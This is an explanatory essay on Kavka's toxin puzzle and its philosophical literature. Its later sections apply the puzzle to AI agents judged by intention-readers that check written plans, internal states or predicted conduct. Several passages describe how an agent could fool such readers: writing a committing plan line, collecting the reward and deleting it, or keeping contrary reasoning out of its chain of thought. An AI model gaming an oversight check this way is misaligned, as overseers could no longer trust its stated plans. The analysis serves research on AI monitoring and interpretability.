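# The Toxin Puzzle for AI Agents Whose Intentions Can Be Read

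## Kavka's offer and the argument that it cannot be won

Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a thought experiment in which a billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending to drink a mild poison, and nothing for actually drinking it. A clear-headed person seems unable to win the money, though it looks easy, because she can foresee that once she has it she will have no reason to drink. Philosophers use the case to ask how far people control their own intentions, and whether it can be rational to carry out a plan after getting its benefit. Both questions also arise for AI systems, whose plans and internal workings other people may be able to inspect.

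### The offer

The toxin makes whoever drinks it painfully ill for a day but does no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay the agent if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the vial tomorrow afternoon. The money would be in her bank account by 10 a.m. tomorrow, hours before she is due to drink, and she would then be free to change her mind and not drink it. To rule out ordinary doubts, Kavka has the agent's spouse, a biochemist, confirm what the toxin does, and her daughter, a lawyer, confirm that the documents the billionaire has signed say what he claims.

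Kavka's original puzzle already includes a mind-reading device. A brain scanner and computer, designed by "the great Doctor X", determines whether the agent intends at midnight to drink the toxin that afternoon. The agent, a cognitive scientist who once studied under Doctor X, has no doubt that it will get the answer right. The machine is an intention-reader, meaning whatever decides, at the moment of reading, whether the agent intends the later act, and therefore whether the agent is paid. Midnight is the reading time and the afternoon is the drinking time. Kavka stipulates that the machine is accurate. He does not describe what it looks for in the brain, because his argument does not depend on it.

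Four outcomes are possible:

| | Agent drinks | Agent does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader finds the intention** | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | $1,000,000 |
| **Reader finds no intention** | A day's illness | Nothing |

In either row, drinking makes the agent ill for a day and earns her nothing. She would still gladly take the top left outcome over the bottom right one, because a million dollars is worth far more to her than avoiding a day's illness. Her difficulty therefore does not come from dread of the toxin.

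### The argument in seven steps

Kavka told his puzzle as a story. Ken Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, turned the reasoning into numbered steps, which go roughly like this:

1. Whether the agent has the money by morning does not depend on what she does in the afternoon.
2. So in the afternoon she will have no good reason to drink.
3. She will have a substantial reason not to drink, namely the pain.
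4. She knows all of this tonight.
5. Nobody can intend to do what she rightly believes she has no good reason, and a substantial reason not, to do.
6. So she cannot form the intention tonight.
7. So she cannot win the money.

Steps 1 to 4 describe the situation, and the argument depends mainly on step 5. This step is a version of the reason constraint, the claim that one cannot intend an act one sees no reason to do and good reason not to do. Levy notes that step 5 could be replaced with the premise that nobody can intend what she knows she will not do, which is close to the belief constraint.

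Kavka's agent almost immediately thinks of intending at midnight to drink the toxin and then changing her mind in the morning. But if that is her plan at midnight, she is planning not to drink, and a scanner looking for an intention to drink will not find one. At most, Kavka says, she intends to intend. Someone who sincerely meant to drink might still change her mind after seeing the money in her account. Levy, drawing on the philosopher David Gauthier, grants that this could happen but denies that anyone could plan it, because adopting the plan would mean intending both to drink and not to drink. An agent might therefore get the best outcome in the table, a million dollars and no illness, by changing her mind, but she cannot plan to get it that way.

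Other ways of winning target particular steps of the argument, but the contract forbids most of them. The agent's son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests that she arrange tonight for a penalty if she fails to drink. She could promise someone who would never release her from the promise, sign away everything she owns to her least favourite political party, or hire a hitman to kill her if the vial is still full. Any of these would make step 2 false by giving her an excellent reason to drink in the afternoon. The contract forbids such outside incentives. It also forbids her to forget the main facts, which would undo step 4, and to hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, which would get around step 5 because the intention would not depend on her view of the reasons.

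The contract cannot forbid the agent from trying to doubt step 1. She tries to convince herself that she must drink in the afternoon to have been paid that morning, and hopes that earlier recipients of the offer won if and only if they drank. Her nephew, a private investigator, reports that she is the first person to get the offer. In an alternative version that Kavka adds, there were earlier recipients, but the winners drank less often than the losers. The rules also allow her to promise herself that she will drink, but this would help only if she were one of the unusual people who take pride in never letting themselves off such a promise. At midnight she is left gritting her teeth and muttering that she will drink the stuff.

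Kavka does not say whether the muttering works. He writes that one either cannot form the intention or would "have extreme difficulty doing so", which is a weaker claim than Levy's step 6. The weaker claim is enough for a puzzle, since people form intentions to do unpleasant things many times a day and this one comes with an enormous reward. Which claim is true affects what we can infer when an agent passes an accurate intention-reader. If forming the intention without the forbidden tricks is impossible, the agent must have misunderstood its situation, used a trick, or found some reason to drink that the argument overlooks. If it is only very hard, the agent may have passed by effort.

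Levy sees three ways to defeat the argument. One could show directly that the agent can form the intention, or that she can drink (and so can intend to), or that it is rational for her to drink (and so she can intend to). Gauthier took the third way, arguing that drinking is part of the best plan available to her. Levy thinks that the intention is rational, because having it is worth a million dollars, but that drinking is still irrational. He adds that even if it would be rational to have an intention, it does not follow that one can have it, and the toxin puzzle may be a case where one cannot.

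### What Kavka concluded

The first of Kavka's two morals is that intentions are only partly voluntary. If an intention were an inner performance, or a command one gives oneself, the agent would only have to do this at midnight. Kavka thinks intentions are better understood as dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, by which he means features of the act or its possible consequences that the agent values. He compares them with beliefs. A reward for believing that it rained yesterday will not produce the belief in someone who remembers the sunshine, because beliefs depend on evidence, and intentions similarly depend on reasons for the act. Kavka adds that lacking a reason for an act stops someone from intending it *at least when* she also has substantial reasons against it, which leaves room for the fact that people sometimes act on a whim, for no reason.

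Buckwalter and Turri (2024) challenge this moral in *Toxic intentions*. From three experiments that grew out of the puzzle, they concluded that the concept of intention contains no such constraint and that people regard intentions as being as voluntary as decisions. If they are right, Kavka cannot rest his case on what the word "intention" means, but he could still be right about what happens inside a person who tries to form the intention. How people apply a concept to a character in a story is weak evidence about whether that character could enter the state that Doctor X's machine detects.

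Kavka's other moral is that reasons for intending can differ from reasons for acting. The agent has, as he puts it, a million reasons to intend to drink and none to drink. People usually judge an intention both by its consequences and by whether the intended act makes sense, and the two judgements nearly always agree, so nobody notices that they are separate. Here they conflict, and the agent must either drink for no benefit, fail to form an intention that would have made her rich, or lose some part of her rationality, for instance by talking herself into the false belief that the money depends on the drinking. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticised both morals, along with the replies of Gauthier and Edward McClennen, another defender of resolute planning. Philosophers still dispute why the agent fails, and Semerani (2025), in *Intentions, action, and reasons.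 A new look at the Toxin Puzzle*, set out to compare several rival explanations.

### The origin in nuclear deterrence

Kavka first saw that there can be reason to intend an act but not to do it when thinking about the Cold War. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) describes a nation, N, that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. N is confident that the threat will work if N really intends to carry it out, but fears that its rival would discover a bluff through leaks or espionage. N also recognises that if the attack came anyway, retaliation would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent civilians, set back the world's recovery, and perhaps add enough fallout to destroy the human race. So N has overwhelming reason to intend to retaliate, but conclusive reason not to retaliate if attacked.

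To explain how this can happen, Kavka introduced the term "autonomous effect" for a consequence of having an intention that occurs whether or not the agent performs the intended act. Most intentions matter only through the acts they lead to. An intention to go shopping, for example, fills the fridge only if somebody goes to the shop. N's intention, by contrast, influences the rival's thinking even if N never acts on it. The million dollars in the toxin puzzle is another autonomous effect. Kavka describes a deliberate intention as both the beginning of the act it aims at and the end of the act of forming it, and says it can be assessed as either.

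Kavka drew several moral paradoxes from the case of N. It can be right to form the intention to do something that it would be wrong to do. But a rational and morally good agent cannot form that intention, because her intentions follow what she thinks she has reason to do. She may therefore have a duty to try to corrupt herself, for example by entering a re-education programme that will make her value revenge more than innocent lives. The second of these claims is an earlier form of the toxin puzzle's argument.

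The toxin puzzle presents the conflict more clearly than the 1978 paper in some respects. In the earlier case, N intends to retaliate if attacked, and if that intention prevents the attack, N never has to decide whether to carry it out. In the toxin puzzle, the person must decide whether to drink that afternoon even if the intention has already won the money. Drinking causes only a stomach-ache, which nobody could have a duty to avoid, so the conflict does not depend on moral reasons. The scanner also replaces the spies of the 1978 paper. Kavka conceded there that few real cases would fit his description, because bluffing would generally be a promising course, but a reliable intention-reader makes bluffing impossible.

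Gauthier disputed the argument about deterrence and later the one about the toxin. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, sided with Kavka against Gauthier but admired most of Gauthier's paper.

### Causal decision theory and Newcomb's problem

Step 2 of the argument assumes that in the afternoon the agent should consider only what drinking would bring about. Causal decision theory makes this assumption precise. Under this theory, an agent should take the past as fixed and choose the act with the best expected effects. To calculate the expected utility of an act A, one multiplies the probability that each possible state of the world S would obtain if the agent did A by the value of doing A in S, then adds the results. These probabilities reflect A's causal influence on S, not the evidence A provides about S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision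 Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. A toss that lands heads is evidence that the next will land heads too, but does not cause it to. Suppose a million dollars is worth V to Kavka's agent, a day's illness lowers her utility by c, and in the afternoon she gives probability p to having been paid. Drinking has an expected utility of pV − c and not drinking has pV. The difference is c whatever the value of p, so she should not drink according to the theory. At midnight, however, having the intention would cause the payment. The intention is therefore worth V minus c times the chance that she goes on to drink, which is a large gain even if she is certain to drink.

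A close relative of the toxin puzzle is Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb and made famous by Nozick (1969) in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has set out two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000. An opaque one contains $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The being has already made its prediction. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever the opaque box contains, so causal decision theory recommends taking both. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, uses conditional probabilities, such as the probability of getting the million given that the agent takes one box. If the being is right 99 times in 100, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000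 and two-boxing $11,000, so evidential decision theory recommends one box. One-boxers do tend to leave richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality, and some add that it would be rational to cultivate in advance a disposition to take one box, though actually taking one box would still be irrational. Levy takes nearly the same position on intending to drink the toxin and drinking it.

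Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle differ in what the agent knows when she acts. In Newcomb's problem, she does not know what is in the opaque box, so her choice is evidence about it. Kavka's agent has seen her bank balance by 10 a.m. If the money is there, she is certain she has been paid whether or not she drinks, so she should not drink under evidential decision theory either. The case against drinking therefore does not depend on preferring causal to evidential reasoning, at least if she judges the act by what she knows in the afternoon. Anyone who thinks she should drink has to judge the act from another standpoint, such as the plan she adopted the night before.

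### When the agent is an AI system

Kavka had to invent Doctor X, but some kind of intention-reader may be practical for an AI system, because people may be able to read the plans it writes, record its internal states while it works, and examine or run its code. They could then measure the intention-reader's accuracy. It is less obvious what the intention-reader should look for. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a formal test for artificial agents. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. If an agent mutters at midnight that it will drink, going quietly to sleep would have been just as good had it guaranteed the payment, so the agent intends to get the payment by muttering. The test, in this form, leaves open whether the agent also intends to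 drink. An AI system may also be able to alter itself, or its developers may alter it, far more directly than a re-education programme alters a person. In his 1978 paper, Kavka listed three kinds of agent to whom a defender might hand over a threat to make it believable, namely people known to be eager for revenge, machines programmed to retaliate automatically, and the defender's own altered future self. An AI system that rewrites its own code so that it will drink is both a programmed machine and an altered future self, and it is unclear whether a contract that rules out hypnotists would also rule that out.

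## What stops someone from forming the intention

Kavka's agent sees no reason to drink the toxin and expects not to drink it. Either fact could be what stops her from intending to. The two are hard to separate in people, because someone who sees no reason to do an unpleasant thing nearly always expects not to do it. An AI agent could more easily have one without the other. For example, an agent that carries out every plan it has written down might see no reason to drink and still be sure that it would. Whether that agent could win the million dollars depends on which of the two facts prevents the intention.

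### The reason constraint

Kavka argued that the agent cannot intend to drink the toxin because she has no reason to drink it, so on his account a larger reward would make no difference. Her predictions about her own behaviour do not matter either. Even if she learned that she would somehow end up drinking, she would still have no reason to drink, and so could not intend to.

How strict this constraint is depends on what counts as a reason. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, takes Kavka to mean a normative reason, one that justifies the act, and objects that people often intend things they think are unjustified, either from weakness of will or because they want to do something bad for its own sake. But Kavka's reasons include anything the agent values about the act, and a smoker who thinks she shouldn't light the next cigarette still values the pleasure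 of it. Refuting Kavka would require an example of someone who intends an act but values nothing about it.

### Ted, who will drink the toxin anyway

Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, set out to construct such a person. He first changed the contract so that the billionaire pays only if the agent is convinced at midnight that she will have no reason to drink the next day. This excludes people with a heroic commitment to honouring their intentions, because Mele thinks the commitment would give them a reason to drink.

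One of Mele's characters, Fred, puts the toxin in his favourite afternoon drink, tea, and arranges to forget about it. At midnight he intends to drink the toxin the next day without noticing. He has a reason to drink tea but none to drink toxin. Fred breaks the rule against forgetting, so he doesn't get the money. He would also drink the toxin unintentionally, so his case doesn't settle whether someone needs a reason in order to intend to drink it knowingly.

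Fred's brother Ted used to drink any liquid toxin near him, at first because he mistook it for water or iced tea and later, when he became more careful, in his sleep. Eventually he discovered that an evil genius was determined to make him drink any nearby toxin that would not kill him, and would not let him get rid of one any other way. Neither Ted nor the genius cares whether Ted drinks on purpose. When the billionaire, who knows nothing of this, makes his offer, Ted thinks that since he is going to drink the toxin anyway, he might as well intend to and get a million dollars. He is convinced that he has no reason to drink it and will have none tomorrow.

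Ted, like ordinary people, lacks a reason to drink, yet he seems able to intend to. Mele explains this by saying that Ted is confident he will drink, while ordinary people are confident they won't. This fits Mele's version of the belief constraint, that one cannot intend to do something while believing that one will not, or probably will not, do it. On this view, the lack of a reason matters only indirectly. Ordinary people notice that they will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to, so they conclude that they won't drink, and that conclusion prevents them from intending to.

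The belief constraint does not require the agent to believe that she will succeed. Mele allows that someone who expects to fail at something may hope to do it or intend to try. Some philosophers reject even this modest constraint. Rudy-Hiller cites Elizabeth Anscombe's suggestion that one can intend to do something while fully believing that one won't. Mele's final diagnosis needs only a weaker claim, that one cannot intend to do something while convinced that one will not even try. This is enough to keep Kavka's agent from forming the intention. Nothing prevents her from drinking, so if she is sure she won't drink, she must be sure she won't try.

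### Could Ted drink on purpose?

Much of Mele's paper deals with Ted's worry about his own case. The philosophers Donald Davidson and Alvin Goldman held that people do something intentionally only if they do it for a reason, and Ted has no reason to drink. If Davidson and Goldman are right, he will drink unintentionally, as usual, and it is hard to see how he can intend to drink while sure that he won't do it intentionally. He might only be predicting that he will drink.

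Ted then realises that he is like his sister Wilma, whose intentions last until she carries them out or deliberately abandons them. He would need a reason to abandon one deliberately. Most people who had won the money would have an excellent reason, because abandoning the intention would spare them a day's illness. Ted would gain nothing by it, since he will drink regardless. So if he forms the intention tonight, it will still be there tomorrow, and it should lead him to drink intentionally, just as his other intentions lead him to act. He decides to drink the toxin at 12:01 p.m. in his kitchen, stirred into a milk shake, and feels as settled on it as he has ever felt about anything.

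If Ted is right about himself, Davidson and Goldman's principle has an exception. Mele asks why an intention to act should require a reason to act. Answering that intentional acts are by definition done for reasons would assume the point in dispute. A better answer is that being convinced they have no reason to do something and a reason not to causes ordinary people to stop seeing it as a real option, so a reward for intending it has no effect on them. But Ted is certain to drink. Only whether he does so on purpose is still open, and he has no preference about that. People who face two equally good options sometimes pick one by tossing a coin, and picking an option is forming an intention. Mele argues that if a coin toss can lead someone to form an intention in such a case, a million dollars can too.

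Mele limits the exception to agents who are convinced that they will do the thing whether or not they intend to. He also explains why the prospect of illness gives Ted no reason to drop his intention. He compares Ted with Sam, who could win a million dollars by swimming the English Channel immediately but knows that he cannot swim. On one view of reasons, Sam has no reason to swim the Channel, because there is no point in trying. On that view, Ted also has no reason not to drink.

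This answer makes Ted a weaker counterexample to Kavka, whose claim covers only people who also have substantial reasons against the act. If Ted has no reason against drinking, the claim does not apply to him. Mele's argument also works on the rival view that Ted has a reason not to drink but would achieve nothing by acting on it, and on that view he does contradict Kavka. Either way, Ted differs from ordinary people in more than his confidence that he will drink. Intending to drink makes him no worse off, whereas an ordinary person who intended to drink and followed through would suffer a day's illness she could have avoided. Ted's case is therefore good evidence that some intentions do not rest on a reason for the act, but weaker evidence that expecting not to drink is the only obstacle for everyone else.

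Kavka suggested to Mele that someone like Ted might not be far-fetched in nuclear deterrence. A president might be convinced that the surviving generals would retaliate after an attack even if he ordered them not to. To deter an attack, he could then intend to retaliate, much as Ted intends to drink.

### Rudy-Hiller's motive

Rudy-Hiller agrees that Ted can win the money and that nothing justifies his drinking the toxin. But he thinks the belief about trying comes from something more basic. According to his principle, an agent cannot intend to do something if she believes that, when the time comes, she will have no motivating reason that could explain her doing it intentionally. A motivating reason is whatever moves someone to act, whether or not it justifies the act. For example, the motive for a terrible crime can explain why someone committed it without justifying it.

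If someone asked Ted why he was drinking, he could answer that he had decided to and had no reason to change his mind. Rudy-Hiller counts this as a motive. Ted's intention and his belief that the stuff in front of him is toxin together motivate him, as a desire and a belief usually would. Ordinary agents can foresee that they would have no such answer, so they expect not even to try.

Why couldn't ordinary agents use the same motive, forming the intention tonight and drinking tomorrow because they had formed it? The difference seems to be that they will have a reason to change their minds and Ted won't. But then the explanation depends on whether the intention would last until the afternoon, which is close to Mele's question of whether the agent will drink. Rudy-Hiller also grants that people sometimes do something merely because they formed the intention to, out of wilfulness. An agent who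 expected to be wilful tomorrow would seem to satisfy his principle, even if nothing about drinking appealed to her.

Rudy-Hiller's account differs more clearly from the belief constraint when an agent knows she will do something only because of a mechanism that bypasses her agency. He thinks she can predict the act but not intend it. Ted is different because he can still choose to drink on purpose. To show that more ordinary people can do this too, Rudy-Hiller describes Laura, who has Tourette syndrome and realises during a boring talk that she will start cursing within a minute. She decides to curse immediately, perhaps to gain a sense of control or make the talk stop. Her case shows that someone can intend what she believes is inevitable, but it does not show that anyone can intend an act without a reason, because Laura has reasons for cursing when she does.

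He also describes Myrna, an academic who could not stick to her deadlines until she installed an email-blocking application that she cannot remove. She can now form reliable intentions to meet deadlines, although she knows that the software makes these intentions reliable. She does have good reasons to meet her deadlines. Her case shows that an intention can be genuine and rational even when its stability depends on an external device.

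### Is the million the wrong kind of reason?

Another explanation concerns the reward itself. Pamela Hieronymi (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, imagines someone whose life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler committed a crime, and who is a terrible liar. Believing that the butler did it would save her life, but this is no evidence that he did. Hieronymi argues that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question, and that we form some attitudes by settling questions. Settling whether the butler did it is forming a belief about his guilt, and deciding whether to drink is forming an intention. The danger to the witness's life bears on a different question, whether the belief would be good to have. If this reason convinces her, she will believe that it would be good to think the butler guilty, and she may try to bring that belief about, but she will not yet have it.

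The million likewise bears on whether the intention to drink would be good to have. An agent who is fully convinced by it will want the intention, and may look for ways to produce it in herself, but she has not decided to drink, which is why trying harder does not help. Hieronymi gave a more familiar example in an interview with Richard Marshall. Someone who has no intention of marrying an unhappy partner might be glad to have the intention, as long as there never had to be a wedding, but wanting to please the partner is not enough to produce it.

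Sometimes, though, a reward for having an intention also becomes a reason for the act. Hieronymi imagines a researcher with a reliable intention detector who asks a volunteer to intend to drink a glass of water. The volunteer decides to drink it, because deciding will produce the intention the researcher wants. Hieronymi holds that in the toxin case, by contrast, the million does not bear on whether to drink.

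Rudy-Hiller objects that people can form intentions for the benefits of having them. For example, someone might decide now between two options so that she can stop thinking about the matter and get on with important work. If this is possible, the fact that the million rewards the intention and not the act cannot by itself explain why the agent fails to form the intention. But someone deciding between two options usually has some reason for the one she picks, while the agent in the puzzle has no reason to drink the toxin.

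Philosophers also disagree about whether the million is a reason to intend. Heuer's *Reasons to Intend* (2018) describes Nishi Shah as arguing that only reasons to act are reasons to intend, and Thomas Pink, Mark Schroeder and Conor McHugh as denying it. Brunero's *The Primacy of the Practical* (2024) uses the toxin puzzle as a standard example of a wrong kind of reason, but sets the dispute aside as one he cannot hope to settle. Heuer's *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons* (2018) doubts that beliefs and intentions share a single wrong-kind-of-reason problem, which would weaken the comparison with the butler. The dispute matters less than it might seem for predicting what an agent will do, because calling the million a reason does not explain how the agent could respond to it by simply intending to drink.

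Semerani finds none of the usual explanations persuasive and thinks they miss the real question. People can intend to do things they have reasons against. They can also intend things they have no particular reason to do when the intention is rewarded. But apparently they cannot intend something they have reasons against for the sake of such a reward. Hieronymi's glass of water is an example of the second case, and Kavka's toxin is an example of the third. If Semerani is right, it would be a mistake to test an AI agent by rewarding it for intending something it has no reason against, such as writing a file that nobody will read. The agent might pass easily and still be unable to intend, for a reward, something it has reasons against.

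### An AI agent that can predict itself

Suppose an AI agent receives the billionaire's offer, with some unwelcome task in place of drinking the toxin, and can predict its own behavior. Let *q* be the probability that it will do the task if it forms the intention tonight, and *r* the probability that it will do the task if it doesn't form the intention. Both are close to 0 for Kavka's agent and close to 1 for Ted. For an agent that carries out all its plans and does nothing unplanned, *q* is close to 1 and *r* is close to 0.

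If *q* is below one half, the agent believes it probably wouldn't drink even if it intended to, so under the belief constraint it cannot have the intention. An agent that predicts itself accurately can therefore intend to drink only if it probably would drink after forming the intention. If such an agent will reconsider once it has the money, and then choose whatever has the best effects, it knows at midnight that it will not drink, and no effort at midnight will change that. An agent that would drink does not face this obstacle, whether it would drink out of habit, through training or because it accepts an argument that drinking is rational. It may still fail to form the intention, because meeting the belief constraint is necessary for an intention but not sufficient.

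The explanations disagree about agents that would drink without seeing any reason to:

| Agent | Reason constraint | Belief constraint | Rudy-Hiller's principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopens the question once it has the money | Cannot intend to drink | Cannot intend to drink | Cannot intend to drink |
| Carries out every plan it forms, but sees no value in doing so | Cannot intend to drink | No obstacle | Probably no obstacle |
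| Knows that a separate program will make it drink, and cannot drink on purpose | Cannot intend to drink | No obstacle | Can only predict that it will drink |

The agent in the middle row is probably the most important for AI, since a developer could plausibly build it. It can consistently either intend to drink and expect to, or do neither, and its forecast will be correct in both cases. The million might lead it to choose the first option, as it does for Ted. But Mele's argument does not cover this agent, because the agent could avoid drinking by not forming the intention, and Mele limits his exception to agents who will perform the act regardless of what they intend. He would expect it to need a reason to drink in order to form the intention. Someone who thinks it can form the intention without one has to reject the reason constraint on other grounds.

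It also matters whether these constraints define what an intention is or only limit what a rational agent can intend. Rudy-Hiller draws this distinction and takes his own principle to be part of what defines intention. He notes that Randolph Clarke treats the claim about not even trying as a constraint on rationality alone. Suppose an AI agent is convinced that it won't try to drink the toxin but has an internal state that resembles an intention to drink it. If the constraint defines intention, that state isn't an intention, and an accurate intention-reader should not pay. If the constraint concerns only rationality, the agent may have a real but irrational intention, in which case the reader should pay.

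An agent that knows itself poorly can have an advantage. If it wrongly expects to drink, the belief constraint does not stop it from intending to, and it may win the money and then not drink. An AI agent that could run a copy of itself through the next afternoon, with the money already in its account, would find it much harder to make this mistake. But it could still get lucky. If *q* is 0.6, for example, the agent does not believe that it probably won't drink, so it can form the intention, and four times in ten it will get the million without the illness.

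## Three things an intention-reader could detect in an AI system

Kavka could leave open what Doctor X's machine looks for, but anyone making the same offer to an AI system would have to tell the engineers what to look for. They could check what the agent has written, what is happening inside it, or what it is going to do. These usually agree in people, but an AI system might write one thing and do another, so the agent's best way of winning depends on which one the engineers check.

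The word "intention" is also ambiguous. Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished an intention for the future (tonight I intend to drink the toxin tomorrow), the intention with which someone acts (I am opening the vial in order to drink it), and intentional action (I am drinking it on purpose). Kavka's machine has to detect an intention for the future. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) recounts her distinction and adds that a leading textbook on multiagent systems calls the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell", and that AI researchers have not agreed on a formal definition.

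### An offer of 1,000 credits

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's computing jobs over 60 steps, taking in information and acting at each one. It has a budget of credits and tries to finish with as many as it can. At step 5, someone offers it 1,000 credits if, at step 10, it intends to run a certain job at step 50. The job costs 100 credits and produces a file that nobody will open. If the agent wins, the credits arrive at step 11, and it may then skip the job. Step 10 is the reading time, and step 50 corresponds to the drinking time. If the agent wins, it gains 1,000 credits by skipping the job or 900 by running it. If it doesn't win, it gains nothing by skipping the job and loses 100 credits by running it.

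There are three ways to build the intention-reader:

| | What goes in | What it checks | What earns the credits | What the offer becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text reader** | The agent's plan file or chain of thought | Whether the text commits the agent to the job | Writing the right words | Payment for a sentence |
| **State reader** | A record of the agent's internal activity at step 10 | Whether the agent represents running the job, as something it intends | Being in the right state | Kavka's offer, or something close to it |
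| **Conduct reader** | The agent's code and weights, and its situation | Whether the agent will run the job at step 50 | Being an agent that will run it | A relative of Newcomb's problem |

### Reading what the agent writes

The text reader is the easiest to satisfy. The agent can add "Step 50: run the job" to its plan, collect the credits at step 11, and then delete the line. Relying on a text reader amounts to treating intentions as commands one gives oneself, a view Kavka rejected. Under that view, his agent could succeed by muttering the intention to himself.

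Engineers could make the reader stricter by giving it everything the agent writes, including its chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many language models write out before they answer or act. If the chain of thought mentions skipping the job once the credits arrive, the reader can refuse to pay. The agent would then have to keep that reasoning out of the text. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives two reasons to think a model could do this, even without trying. Chains of thought are often unfaithful (they misdescribe the processes behind the answer), and they are likely to leave out important beliefs and goals. How much a text reader can detect therefore depends on how fully and accurately a particular model writes down its reasoning, which researchers have to measure.

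*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes another problem. The best evidence that a person is deceiving someone is an action that contradicts what the person claims to believe. A chatbot mostly produces text, so when it contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement gives its real belief. Observers can also make good guesses about what an animal wants, but they are unsure what goals, if any, a language model has. An agent that runs jobs does act, and its behaviour at step 50 would be good evidence of whether its plan was sincere, but the text reader has already paid by then.

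A written plan can still matter more to an AI agent than muttering does to a person. If the agent rereads its plan file at every step and usually does whatever the file lists for that step, leaving the line in place will probably cause it to run the job. Depending on what an intention has to do, writing the line might then be part of forming the intention, and not merely a claim to have formed it.

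### Intentions as parts of plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman's answer is that intentions are settled parts of plans. Van Hees and Roy (2007) summarize his view in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*. A plan is a structured set of intentions, with general ones, such as going to Paris, at the top and specific ones, such as taking the 9.15 train, beneath them. Plans usually have gaps that the agent fills in later. A rational plan contains no conflicting intentions and includes the means to its ends. It is also stable, meaning that the agent is not disposed to reconsider its intentions unless something unforeseen happens.

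Bratman's account influenced how computer scientists design agents. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes an intention as a commitment that filters an agent's later options, so that the agent does not have to reconsider every possible action at every moment. In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formally defined intention as choice with commitment. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists the roles that intentions play in this approach, which include giving the agent the problem of working out how to achieve them, limiting which further intentions it can adopt, and leading it to track whether its attempts succeed.

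An agent that intended at step 10 to run the job at step 50 would keep 100 credits in reserve and turn down other work that needed the same machine at step 50. It would check that the input files existed, and it might try again if the job crashed. An agent that wrote the line only to get paid would have no reason to do any of this. Most of these signs would appear after step 10, but the engineers could create one earlier by offering the agent a conflicting booking for step 50 just before the reading. An agent that only wanted the credits would also turn down a booking worth less than 1,000 credits, so the check would make pretending cost more but wouldn't rule it out.

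In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring AI systems on signs of this kind. Their test rates a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, then averages the scores. Temporal commitment includes whether the system maintains its plans when interrupted. They have not yet validated the test and warn that a system might simulate these features during an evaluation. Even a reliable score would show only how firmly the agent keeps to its plans in general, not whether it had adopted this plan.

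On Bratman's account, the payment at step 11 is an odd reason to reconsider, because the agent knew at step 10 that it was coming. But the stability of an intention gives the agent reason not to reconsider only once it has settled on running the job, and an agent that expects to reopen the question at step 11 has not settled it.

An intention-reader could easily find the intentions of a belief-desire-intention system. These agents, whose design draws on Bratman, represent their intentions explicitly, so the reader could look up whether running the job is among them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* points out that these frameworks treat intention as a basic notion and do not combine easily with systems that learn from data. A language model has no explicit list of intentions, so engineers would have to find something inside it that plays the same role.

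### Reading an internal state

The state reader is the closest to Doctor X's machine. It looks for the intention in the model's activations, the numbers that its network computes as it runs. Chalmers challenges AI researchers to carry out a more ambitious version of this task, which he calls "thought logging". A thought-logging system would record an AI system's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs, desires and intentions, over time. For the agent in the example, the log for step 10 might include "Intention: I run the job at step 50".

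Chalmers stresses that such a log must record both the proposition and the agent's attitude toward it. An agent that has just read the offer will almost certainly represent the job and step 50, but it might be planning to run the job, planning to skip it, or imagining what would happen if it ran it. If the detector picked up only the topic, every agent that had thought about the offer would be paid. Current tools are better at detecting topics than attitudes. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many separate features, to find features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for neuroscience. Chalmers thinks it is unclear whether these tools can find attitudes such as goals.

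Another tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to recover some piece of information from a network's activations. Chalmers describes work in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to recover the positions of the pieces. When they altered the activations so that a black piece registered as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board, which suggests that it was using the information. Training the probes required knowing where the pieces were, and Chalmers thinks the method does not obviously extend to goals, because researchers lack independent information about them.

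The same problem arises for intentions. If the engineers label their training examples by what the agent wrote, the probe will learn to find whatever accompanies writing a plan. If they label them by what the agent later did, it will learn to predict what the agent will do. In most of their examples, the agent would probably have sincerely written down an ordinary plan and then carried it out because it was useful. The engineers could not tell from those examples which of these things the probe had learned. The offer of 1,000 credits is designed to create a case where they differ.

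If the state reader finds a state that looks like an intention and the agent then skips the job, it may not be clear whether the state was an intention. Chalmers describes two principles that philosophers use to explain what an internal state represents. Under the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about, as a neuron in the visual system represents edges because it fires when there are edges. Under the second, what a state represents depends on how the system uses it, particularly on the behaviour it drives. The first principle does not help much with an intention, since the act does not exist yet, so the answer depends mostly on how the system uses the state.

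Use plausibly requires that states of this kind lead to the act unless the agent reconsiders or something prevents it. Requiring them to lead to the act every time would be too strict, because people sometimes change their minds, as Kavka's contract allows, or run into obstacles. Engineers could test for use by erasing the state in a copy of the agent at step 10 and seeing whether the copy became less likely to run the job. If erasing it made no difference, the state would not be functioning as an intention.

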